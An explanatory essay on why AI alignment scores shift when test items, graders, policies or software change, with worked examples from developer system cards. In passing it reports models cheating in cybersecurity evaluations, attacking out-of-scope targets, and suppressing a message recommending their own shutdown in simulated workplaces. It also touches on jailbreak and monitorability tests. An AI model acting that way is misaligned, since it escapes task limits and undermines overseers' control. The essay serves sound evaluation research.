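# Telling Real Change in a Model's Alignment from Change in the Test Items

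## Why a score can move when the model has not

An alignment metric is a number that summarises how often an AI model behaves as its developers intend, or fails to, on a set of test items, each of which is a prompt, a conversation or a simulated task. Different metrics count different failures, such as explaining how to commit a crime, claiming to have run a check that was never run, or spending a user's money without asking. People mostly use these numbers to make comparisons. For example, they check whether this year's model has a lower score for deceiving users than last year's did.

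Comparing two scores is sound only if they come from equivalent tests, and often they don't. Developers drop items that every recent model passes, write harder ones, and add new kinds of task as people use models in new ways. A score can then rise or fall even though the model's behaviour has stayed the same or changed in the opposite direction.

### Who measures, and who decides what failed

Developers publish most alignment metrics in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, reports an "overall misaligned outcome rate" for tasks in realistic workplace software such as email, web browsers and sales tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.8%. Anthropic runs an automated audit of its models and summarizes the result as "overall misaligned behavior". On that measure, Anthropic found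 Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5.

Outside evaluators publish such figures too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted the share of cybersecurity test runs in which a model tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task, or breaking a stated rule, to reach a goal by a shortcut. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has searched the transcripts of earlier agent tests for successful cheating. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, instead of only answering.)

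All these numbers depend on a grader, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Because test sets are large, the grader is usually a language model. For the content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models checked each output against the company's policies. AISI's grader reads the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and labels both the run and its individual steps.

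Some developers report the share of items a model passes, and others report the share it fails. A safe-completion rate of 97% is a failure rate of 3%, and it is easier to express every score as a failure rate.

### The crude rate

Evaluators sort similar items into categories, which statisticians call strata. OpenAI's workplace test has seven categories. Sol's failure rate was 38.0% for unauthorised transactions, 14.1% for data exfiltration (sending private data where it should not go) and 0.4% for circumventing restrictions. Each of these figures is a category rate. The mix is the share of test items in each category.

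The crude rate is the failure rate over all the items as sampled, with no adjustment for the mix. If sₖ is the share of items in category k, and rₖ the failure rate in that category, then

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

or, in words, the sum over categories of share times category rate. The shares add up to 1, so R is a weighted average and has to lie somewhere between the lowest category rate and the highest. Where exactly depends on the shares. If each workplace task belongs to one category, OpenAI could have obtained any overall figure for Sol between 0.4% and 38.0% by choosing different numbers of tasks of each kind, without touching the model.

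Suppose an evaluator tests an old model on a set in which 80% of the items are ordinary requests and 20% are agent tasks. By the time a new model arrives, agents have become more important, so the evaluator tests it on a set with equal numbers of each.

| | Old model: share of items | Old model: failure rate | New model: share of items | New model: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
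| Agent tasks | 20% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Crude rate | | 5.6% | | 8.0% |

The old model's crude rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. The new model's is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8.0%. Out of every 1,000 items, the old model fails 56, including 40 agent tasks, and the new model fails 80, including 75 agent tasks. The new model is better at both ordinary requests and agent tasks, but a reader who sees only the crude rates will conclude that alignment got worse by 2.4 percentage points.

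### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which an association appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data. The overall case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China, but the rate within every age group was higher in China. Both can be true only because a larger share of Italy's cases were in the age groups in which the disease kills more often.

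The arithmetic in such cases is correct. A reversal occurs only when the grouping is related to both the outcome and the thing being compared. In the two-model example, agent tasks produce more failures than ordinary requests, and the new model was tested on more agent tasks.

If a is the share of agent tasks, the old model's crude rate is 2 + 18a percent and the new model's is 1 + 14a percent. When both models face the same mix of tasks, the new model's rate is lower by 1 + 4a percentage points, which is at least 1 point for any mix. When the mixes differ, the order can reverse. Compared with the old model's published 5.6%, the new model looks worse once agent tasks make up more than about a third of its test.

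Some improvements are so large that no change of mix can hide them. If the new model had failed 1% of ordinary requests and 1.5% of agent tasks, its failure rate in its worst category would have been lower than the old model's in its best, so it would have looked better under any mix. A change of mix can make a better model look worse when the two models' ranges of failure rates overlap, as 2–20% and 1–15% do.

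A complete reversal is rare in random data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which the probability was 3% or less. That may not reassure an evaluator much, because developers do not choose test mixes at random. They add the tasks that matter to them at the time, and often the ones that current models get wrong.

A change in the test mix can mislead even without a full reversal. The old model, unchanged, has a crude rate of 11.0% on the new 50/50 set, nearly double the published 5.6%. The error can also make a model look better than it is. If a later model fails 3% of ordinary requests and 25% of agent tasks, it is worse than the old model on both. But on a set with only 5% agent tasks, its crude rate would be 4.1%, an apparent improvement on 5.6%. This second error is worse for anyone relying on the metric as a warning.

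Work on capability benchmarks, which measure skill instead of alignment, suggests that scores differ enough between categories for a change in the mix of items to move the overall score. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 language model benchmarks with models from five families, and trimmed the overrepresented subject areas in each. Overall scores shifted substantially on benchmarks where performance was uneven across areas, and stayed comparatively stable where it was even. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs reversed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Pairs with nearly equal overall scores, a median of 1.24 points apart, still differed by a median of 4.70 points in their subject profiles.

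The 8.0% is still the correct failure rate for the new model on that set of items, and if users have really moved half their work to agent tasks, it is roughly the failure rate they will see. But we can't tell from it whether the model improved.

Other fields have long dealt with the same problem. Price statisticians measure inflation while the goods in the shops keep changing, so they track a fixed basket of goods and chain short comparisons into long ones. Demographers compare death rates between younger and older populations by reweighting them to a standard age structure. Designers of educational tests use questions shared between different exam papers to put the papers on one scale of difficulty.

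### What else can move a score

Besides the mix, five things can move a crude rate: the model itself, the particular items within a category, the grader or the policy it applies, the test software, and chance. OpenAI advises against directly comparing scores in the Astra card with scores that appear only in earlier cards, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time.

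Readers want to know whether the model has changed, but one model name can cover more than one version. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI took its comparison values for models already in service, such as o3, from their latest versions, and noted that these might differ slightly from the values at launch. An "old model" in a results table may therefore be a later version than the one first released.

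Items within a category can change while the category keeps its name. AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and looked for attacks on outside targets. OpenAI reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A category called "out-of-scope attacks" could therefore score anywhere from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how many items had the clearer wording. This is the mix problem within a single category. Finer categories would expose it, but each would contain fewer items, eventually too few to measure anything.

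A change in the grader can change the score even when the model's outputs stay the same. If a developer tightens its content policy, some answers that used to pass will fail. The score also changes when the grader gets better at detecting failures. If a model fails 20% of agent tasks and the grader catches 80% of those failures with no false alarms, the measured failure rate is 16%. With a grader that catches 95%, the measured rate rises to 19%, so the model appears worse only because the measurement improved. AISI revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false positives, and it treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases.

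Test software affects scores most when the model is tested as an agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, list the parts that surround the model in such a test: the harness (the program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls), the prompts, the memory, the search service or simulated environment, and the limits on computing. Identical model weights can give different outputs on different inference engines, the programs that run the model. In a long task, one small divergence alters the next tool call and everything after it. A provider's content filter may also block a request before the model processes it, and a test that looks only at final answers may then record a failure by the model. On a test of harmful requests, the same block would presumably count as good behaviour, although the model played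 no part in it.

OpenAI's workplace test shows how much a score can depend on the agent's instructions. The 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra come from runs without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, Sol's rate was 8.0% and Astra's was 3.0%, so the gap between the models shrank from 15.4 points to 5.0. Someone who compared Sol without the policy to Astra with it would credit the new model with an improvement that the policy alone could mostly have produced. Zhu and colleagues conclude that evaluators may attribute a difference to the model only when they have fixed, matched or adjusted for everything else, and that even then the finding applies only to that setup.

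A score can also move by chance, because a model can respond differently to the same item on two occasions and the items are only a sample of those the evaluator might have written. A model with a true failure rate of 20% on agent tasks will score between about 14.5% and 25.5% on a fresh set of 200 items 95% of the time. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI attributed several small regressions to "natural noise" but treated others, including one on threatening hate speech, as statistically significant. The two-category example treats its failure rates as exact, but a real test can only estimate them. If each model in that example were tested on 1,000 items in total, chance alone could still produce the fall from 20% to 15% on agent tasks.

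## Finding out what changed between two measurements

Before adjusting a score for changes in the test, an evaluator needs to list every difference between the two measurements and, where possible, record how far each one moved the score. The list should cover six things.

| Possible change | Where it shows | How to isolate its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Item counts or identifiers; notes on added and removed items | Recompute the old score on the items that both sets share |
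| Categories | New, missing, merged or renamed rows | Sort the old items into the new categories and recompute |
| Policy | The date and wording of the rules that define a failure | Regrade stored responses under both policies |
| Grader | The grading model's name, its instructions and the scoring formula | Regrade stored responses with both graders |
| Test software | Version numbers, time limits, tools and system prompts | Rerun one unchanged model on both setups |
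| Model version | A dated model name | Run both versions on one unchanged test |

### Regrading and rerunning

Regrading means scoring stored responses with a different grader, or with the same grader under a different policy. The responses stay fixed, so the model, the items and the software cannot cause any change in the score. The old model in the two-category example failed 56 of 1,000 items. If a new grader marks 71 of the same 1,000 responses as failures, changing the grader has added 1.5 percentage points, and a new model scored by the new grader should be compared with 7.1%, not 5.6%. Reading the responses on which the graders disagree can show which figure is more accurate. If the new grader caught 18 real failures that the old one missed, and cleared 3 harmless responses that the old one had flagged, then 7.1% is the better estimate of the old model's failure rate.

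Changing the scoring formula can reverse a ranking even when every response stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes an example from HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI began subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest score of five models before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). OpenAI published both scores, so readers can see the formula's effect.

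Regrading cannot measure a change that alters what the model writes, such as a new item, a longer time limit or a different system prompt. For those, the evaluator takes one model, keeps its version fixed, and runs it on the old setup and the new one. If several things changed at once, the rerun gives only their combined effect, so it helps to switch them one at a time. A second run on the old setup shows how much the score varies by chance. (Rerunning every older model on the new test goes further, and restores the comparison itself.)

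An evaluator can regrade an agent test only if they kept the full record of actions and tool results, not just the final answer, and can compare two graders only if the old one still runs.

Outside readers usually don't have the model's responses or the test items. But developers often publish scores for the same model in successive system cards, and a difference between those scores can't be due to improvement in a newer model.

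### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI used to report a "Standard" evaluation of requests for disallowed content. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI described this set as saturated, meaning that recent models did almost perfectly on it, so it no longer picked up small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with the Production Benchmarks, a harder set of multi-turn conversations built around cases its existing models still got wrong. As OpenAI points out, failure rates on such a set are much higher than in ordinary use. The switch alone therefore made every model look worse.

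The Production Benchmarks have changed since then. OpenAI has published scores on them for gpt-5.1-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1, in five system cards. These are the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025), the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the GPT-5.5 card (April 2026), and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The table converts OpenAI's pass scores to failure rates, so 0.860 appears as 14.0%.

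| Failure rate of gpt-5.1-thinking | November 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit | 14.0% | 14.4% | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Violent illicit | 6.6% | – | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Harassment | 25.3% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate | 16.1% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Violence | 7.0% | 7.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Sexual | 10.5% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
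| Sexual content involving minors | 9.9% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Self-harm | 4.2% and 5.0% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 7.4% |

Two rows needed some matching. In November, OpenAI split self-harm into intent and instructions. In December, it reported a single row called "illicit". That row probably covers only non-violent requests, because its score for a sister model, gpt-5.1-instant, equals that model's November score for non-violent requests.

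Between November and April, the failure rate under one model name fell by 13 points on non-violent illicit requests and rose by 13 points on violence. The two shifts cancel, and the unweighted average across the eight categories with a single row in both cards is 11.2% in both months. A reader who checked only the average would have concluded that the test was stable.

GPT-5.5 failed 15.4% of the violence items in April (a score of 0.846). That is more than double GPT-5.1's rate in the November card, but about a quarter below GPT-5.1's rate in the April card. So the same result looks like a serious regression if the baseline comes from the November card and a modest improvement if it comes from the April card.

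The intermediate cards help date the jumps. The non-violent illicit rate was still 16.3% on 5 March and had dropped to 1.0% by 23 April. The violence rate changed twice, between December and March and again between March and April, so a single revision of the test can't explain all the changes.

A reader can sometimes work out the size of a test from its scores. If each item counts once, as a pass or a fail, every score on a 65-item test is a multiple of 1/65. All the violence scores in the April card are such multiples: 0.800 is 52/65, 0.831 is 54/65, 0.846 is 55/65 and 0.877 is 57/65. The July scores also fit a 65-item test. The November and December scores instead fit a test of 129 items, 9 of which GPT-5.1 failed. OpenAI seems to have replaced the violence items with a set about half as large.

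The March card appears to mix the two situations. GPT-5.4's violence score, 0.831, is a multiple of 1/65, but the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (0.855 and 0.909) are not. Most likely, OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.4 on the new items but was still reporting the older models' results from another set. The April results support this explanation, because all nine of GPT-5.4's scores are unchanged to the third decimal, while seven of the nine changed for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

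If so, some of the comparisons in the March card were unsound. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of violence items in both March and April, but GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 14.5% to 20.0%, so GPT-5.4 looked worse than GPT-5.1 in March and better in April. In March, OpenAI also reported a statistically significant improvement on non-violent illicit requests, from a failure rate of 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. In April, GPT-5.2's rate was 0.7%, which reduced the improvement to almost nothing.

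The April comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.1 on violence is sounder, but it uses only 65 items. GPT-5.5 failed 10 (15.4%) and GPT-5.1 failed 13 (20.0%), a difference of three conversations. In July, GPT-5.5's failure rate was also 20.0%. The two models are probably about level on violence, and the apparent doubling since November probably came from a change in the test.

### Two caveats

The conclusion that the test changed is an inference here, because OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of older models. An update to GPT-5.1 could in principle explain the jumps, and updates can change results a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates to that model family, reports results for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On gore, the original version fails 39.6% of items, the May update 20.3% and the June update 17.3%.

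Still, a change in the test better explains most of the change in GPT-5.1's scores, because GPT-5.2's scores moved with them. GPT-5.2's violence failure rate rose from 4.7% in December to 9.1% in March and 12.3% in April, and its non-violent illicit rate also fell steeply between March and April. One change to the items or grader would be enough to produce this pattern, whereas separate updates to the two older models would have to coincide.

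In another case, dated version names rule out a model update as the cause of a changed score. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a 49.3% failure rate for the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant on emotional reliance, a new category for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Two weeks later, the GPT-5.1 card reported a rate of 31.2% for the same version. OpenAI had warned in October that its new evaluations might change.

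A category's definition may also have changed while its name stayed the same. OpenAI later renamed "violence" to "gore" and explained that the policy covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content, not violent roleplay or help with real violence. It said that only the name had changed, not the underlying evaluation, which may well be true of the test as it stood that spring. But if OpenAI had already narrowed the category during the winter, we would expect a smaller set of items and a different failure rate.

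### Merged, renamed and dropped tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) introduced the name "gore" and merged "hate" and "harassment" into one evaluation to remove overlaps. Renaming a category requires only a note, but merging categories requires new scores for every model in the table, and the July card seems to lack them.

When two categories merge and keep all their items, a model's failure rate on the combined set must lie between its two earlier rates. In April, GPT-5.1 failed 19.2% of the hate items and 29.4% of the harassment items. Its July rate on the merged test is 19.2%, the same as its old hate score, and the July rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also match their old hate scores. OpenAI probably reused the old hate scores for all three models. GPT-5.5 had April rates of 13.2% and 17.8%, but its July rate is zero. Merging could have produced that zero only by removing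 every conversation that GPT-5.5 had failed. The July table shows hate failures falling from 19.2% for GPT-5.1 to zero for GPT-5.5, but much of that fall may come from comparing two different tests.

In April, OpenAI cautioned only that older values "may vary slightly". In July it added that scores from outside the current table should generally not be treated as comparable, and it repeated this advice in September's GPT-6 Astra card. Judging by the hate row, scores within one table may not be comparable either. A column that repeats an earlier card to the third decimal is probably an old measurement, and the reader should check whether the test has changed since.

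Dropping a test also changes any average that included it. OpenAI measures "monitorability", or how well a second model (the monitor) can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, and averages the results over a suite of tests. The GPT-5.5 card leaves out two of these tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. The revised online version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 24 April, reports substantial regressions for GPT-5.4 on both, which OpenAI attributes largely to faulty grading. For Anti-Scheming, OpenAI found that the monitor looked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the answer grader looked for one particular failure.

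It is reasonable to withdraw a test for that reason, but doing so still changes the average. Suppose a model scores 90% on eleven tests and 60% on two others. Its average is 85.4% with all thirteen tests and 90% without those two. A comparison with an older model is fair only if the older model's average leaves out the same two tests.

Changing the analysis can also reverse a finding, as happened when OpenAI revised the GPT-5.4 card. In the original March version, OpenAI reported that monitorability had improved substantially on a group of tests called agentic misalignment and had declined on tasks designed to be impossible. Both findings reversed after OpenAI adopted a filtering method meant to make the estimates less sensitive to noise. An inventory of changes should therefore include the steps between the grader's marks and the published number.

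### Errors by the grader

A grader can wrongly fail a new model's responses in a way it did not with older models. In April, GPT-5.5's failure rate for hate content was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which do not break its policy. It left the number in the table with an asterisk. Correcting the grading would probably have lowered the rate, and may partly explain why GPT-5.5's rate was zero by July.

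Developers sometimes publish a regression before anyone finds an error in the measurement. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 handled images combined with requests about self-harm worse than its predecessor did, failing 6.4% of them compared with 2.4%. In December, OpenAI reviewed the failures and found false positives caused by the grader. In March, the failure rate listed for GPT-5.1 was 1.3%. A model update may have contributed to the drop, but grading errors probably accounted for much of the regression reported in November.

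In both cases OpenAI found the problem by having people read the failures. This takes little time when a category has a few dozen items, and it should come before any statistical adjustment, since reweighting wrong grades doesn't correct them. But evaluators tend to investigate bad results more often than good ones. If they correct only the false alarms and never look for failures that the grader missed, scores will drift towards making the model look safer. Reading a sample of the passes as well would guard against this.

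### Changes to items and test software

Removing easy items raises a failure rate without any change in behaviour. OpenAI's older jailbreak test, adapted from the academic benchmark StrongReject, combines known tricks for getting around a model's refusals with requests for disallowed content. In the October addendum, the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant failed between 3.3% and 7.4% of the items in each of four categories. In the November card, its overall failure rate was 31.7%, which is higher than any weighting of those four rates could produce.

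In December, OpenAI explained that it had filtered out the examples on which all its models were consistently safe. It had evidently done so by November, because two models have identical scores in the November and December cards. If the filter removed only items that the models always passed, the number of failures stayed the same while the number of items shrank, so dividing the old failure rate by the new one gives the share of items kept. For the August version, which went from 3.3–7.4% to 31.7%, that share is between 10% and 23%. For the 3 October version, which went from 1.9–4.3% to 15.0%, it is between 13% and 29%. The two ranges overlap, so a single filter that kept roughly 13% to 23% of the items would account for both changes.

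Changes to the test software can have effects just as large. OpenAI also estimates failure rates in ordinary use by having a new model take past ChatGPT conversations and write the last reply again. Its estimate of how many replies would be marked as potentially breaking the harassment policy fell 85%, from about 56 in 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But when OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through the July simulation, it found no significant difference between the two models on harassment. OpenAI explained that it had changed the simulation so much since April that the two sets of estimates were not comparable.

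Other parts of the record can show whether the responses changed. In the March card, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 on HealthBench, with responses averaging 3,311 characters. In April, after OpenAI updated the test's implementation, the score before any length adjustment was 55.7 and the average response was 2,275 characters. If both lengths are right, the model wrote different responses in April, so regrading the March ones could not have explained the fall. Only a rerun under the old implementation could show whether the test or the model's settings caused it.

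### Version labels

Readers have to work out what changed because the changes aren't labelled. Software developers solved a similar problem by numbering their releases, and the UK AI Security Institute does the same for the tests in its public library, Inspect Evals. According to the library's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, every test has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect the results, for example a new dataset, prompt, time limit or scoring rule. The letter changes when only the way of calling the test has changed, as when a setting is renamed. Results from 3-A can therefore be compared with results from 3-B, but may not be comparable with results from 4-A.

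The guide illustrates this with MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for AI agents. Version 4-B added settings for processor and memory use and raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. The longer limit moved the version number from 3 to 4 because an agent with more time may submit better work. Suppose 90.9% of GPT-4o's submissions were valid on version 3 and 95.5% of GPT-5's were valid on version 4. Some or all of that 4.6-point gain could come from the extra time. In the guide's made-up figures, GPT-4o reaches 92.0% when rerun on version 4, which cuts the gain to 3.5 points. The standard error for each model is between 4 and 6 points, so even the corrected gain could be noise.

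Each run's log includes the label and the versions of the software packages. A changelog lists what changed and links to the code edits. Someone who finds two different numbers can look up the reason in a minute, then decide whether to rerun the old model on the new version or install the old version and run the new model on it.

Labels depend on the maintainers' judgement of what could affect a score, and they cover only what the maintainers control. If a company updates a hosted model used as the grader or as the model under test, the results can change while the label stays at 4-B. A complete record would also include the dated versions of both models, the text of the policy, and the responses, so someone can regrade them later.

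## Choosing the mix of situations the score should stand for

After listing what changed, an evaluator compares the two models on the same mix of situations. This requires a standard mix, which is a stated set of category shares that the evaluator applies to every model. Someone has to choose those shares, because the test results can't supply them, and the choice can determine whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one.

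Whether a model's overall failure rate rises or falls can depend on how the categories are weighted. In OpenAI's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 failed less often than GPT-5.4 on harassment, violence and violent illicit behaviour, and more often in the other six categories of disallowed content. If all nine categories count equally, the failure rate rises from 6.4% for GPT-5.4 to 8.2% for GPT-5.5. If harassment gets half the weight and the other eight categories share the rest, it falls from 12.8% to 12.4%. Neither result is strong evidence about GPT-5.5, because most of the regressions are small enough to be noise and the hate score contains a known grading error.

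NIST distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy over the larger population of similar questions. The second is undefined until someone specifies the population. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that testing a self-driving car on certain roads, in certain weather and traffic, supports a claim about those conditions only, so the conditions are part of the claim.

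The mix of situations doesn't always affect the ranking much. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, tripled the weight of one grading category at a time, and no model moved by more than one place. But in *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares methods of finding the right set of instructions for an agent, the leading method changed as one type of query went from none of the weight to half of it, even though every prediction stayed the same. Rankings should depend more on the mix when two models have different weak spots than when one beats the other by a similar margin nearly everywhere.

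### Five candidates

| Standard mix | Question it answers | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | How does the model do across the listed kinds of situation? | Researchers looking for weak spots without usage data |
| Usage at a base date | Would the new model have failed less often at the work people were doing then? | Anyone tracking models over several years |
| Current usage | How often do failures occur in use now? | Users, and developers deciding on a release |
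| Severity of harm | How much damage do the failures do? | Safety teams, regulators, insurers |
| Coverage of a written specification | How much of its developer's rules does the model follow? | Developers, and outsiders holding them to their rules |

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the categories are divided. Hate and harassment make up two ninths of an equally weighted score as separate categories, but one eighth if they are merged. If GPT-5.5's failure rate on the merged category were halfway between its two April rates, its equally weighted average would fall from 8.2% to 7.3% even though its responses were the same. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that giving its component benchmarks equal weight changed parts of the model ranking, and it recommends publishing the separate results and alternative weightings next to any overall score.

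Weighting situations by how often they occur in real use gives the score a clearer meaning, but usage changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period in service and from its predecessor's. With the same model and software, the largest difference in any failure rate between the two sets was about 2.5-fold. They also tracked weekly failure rates in ChatGPT and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, although system prompt updates may explain some of that. Recent traffic probably predicts the coming months better, while a longer window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal swings.

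"Usage" also needs a definition. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, developers' direct use of the models, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so their failure rates describe consumer chat. Someone running a coding agent would need a different mix.

Outsiders can't see this traffic, but they can use a public collection of conversations as a base-date mix. WildChat holds a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, gave about 100,000 of them to recent OpenAI models. On average, the resulting failure rates were within roughly a factor of three of those in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most tied to agent work than for the rest. We should expect such errors from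 a fixed mix that is two or three years old. The mix still allows the same comparison every year, but for a kind of use that people have partly moved away from.

Evaluators can weight failures by severity, since some matter far more than others. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue coding sessions from inside the company, and its monitor rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse across several categories, but nearly all the problems were of low severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. So GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.4 if every flagged response counts the same, but the two are tied if only levels 3 and 4 count. Evaluators can't measure how many minor failures equal one serious one, so those who use severity weights should publish them alongside the unweighted rates.

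Another way to choose the mix is to base it on a written specification, such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts on 225 "focus areas", each an important clause of the document. A grading model scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response complies if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o failed 28% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking 11% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 13%.

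This mix covers rules that a usage sample might hardly touch, but each clause gets only two or three prompts, however often it comes up in use. A section of the document with many clauses therefore gets a large weight. For this reason, Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously and suggest comparing models section by section. The mix will also change whenever OpenAI revises the document, and the older models sometimes fail on rules that OpenAI wrote after training those models.

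### Propensity and prevalence

GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment items in the Production Benchmarks. In April, OpenAI estimated the harassment rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic at about 0.056% of replies. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, but both can be right because they cover different mixes of situations.

The benchmark measures propensity, which is how often a model fails in a given situation. The traffic estimate measures prevalence, which is the share of all replies in actual use that are failures. Prevalence depends on the model's propensity in each situation and on how often users create that situation. If every harassment failure came from conversations as difficult as the benchmark's, such conversations would make up about 0.3% of traffic, because a 17.8% failure rate on 0.3% of traffic gives a prevalence of roughly 0.05%. If these conversations became twice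 as common, prevalence would double even if the model stayed the same.

A parent or regulator who asks how often ChatGPT harasses people needs the prevalence, which is estimated at 0.056%. OpenAI expects the real figure to be lower because the estimate ignores other safeguards around the model. Someone who wants to know what happens when a user pushes for abuse needs the propensity, which is 17.8%. Either figure would badly mislead someone asking the other question.

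Challenging items also make failures easier to find. At a failure rate of 17.8%, an evaluator needs about 560 replies to see 100 failures, compared with nearly 180,000 at a rate of 0.056%. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

A change in a model's score on challenging items is a poor guide to how its behaviour will change in real use. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real use had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions based on the new model's answers to representative conversations from earlier traffic were right 92% of the time, although the researchers analysed all but the latest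 release in hindsight.

However, Sheahan and Carroll compared 11 models on WildChat and on Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, and found almost the same ranking. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something general about a model's safety, or that common, minor failures may dominate Petri's overall score as well. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is no reason to trust the ranking for rare, serious failures.

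Even a propensity depends on who designed the situation. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings, most of them workplaces, where a model could, for example, suppress a message recommending its own shutdown. Their first versions typically produced no such behaviour, so they changed the settings until some appeared. The absolute rate therefore partly reflects how much they changed the settings, so they report how the rate changes when one feature of the situation changes, such as whether the model's goals conflict with those of the people it works for.

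### The prime-number test

In the summer of 2023, many people believed GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study seemed to prove it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. All four versions usually answered without checking for divisors. The critics concluded that OpenAI's updates had changed how the models tended to answer,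 and that the study offered no evidence of lost ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 classified 70.4% of them correctly in March and 99.8% in June. Given its accuracy on primes and on composites, we can work out its overall accuracy for any mix of the two.

| Share of primes in the test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
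|---|---|---|
| 100% (original study) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% (revised study) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% (as among all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73.4% | 89.1% |

The change from March to June is a collapse, a large decline or a clear improvement, depending on the mix. The mix in the last row is the most "representative", but a model could score 89% on it by answering "composite" every time. The equal mix measures ability better because always giving the same answer scores only 50%.

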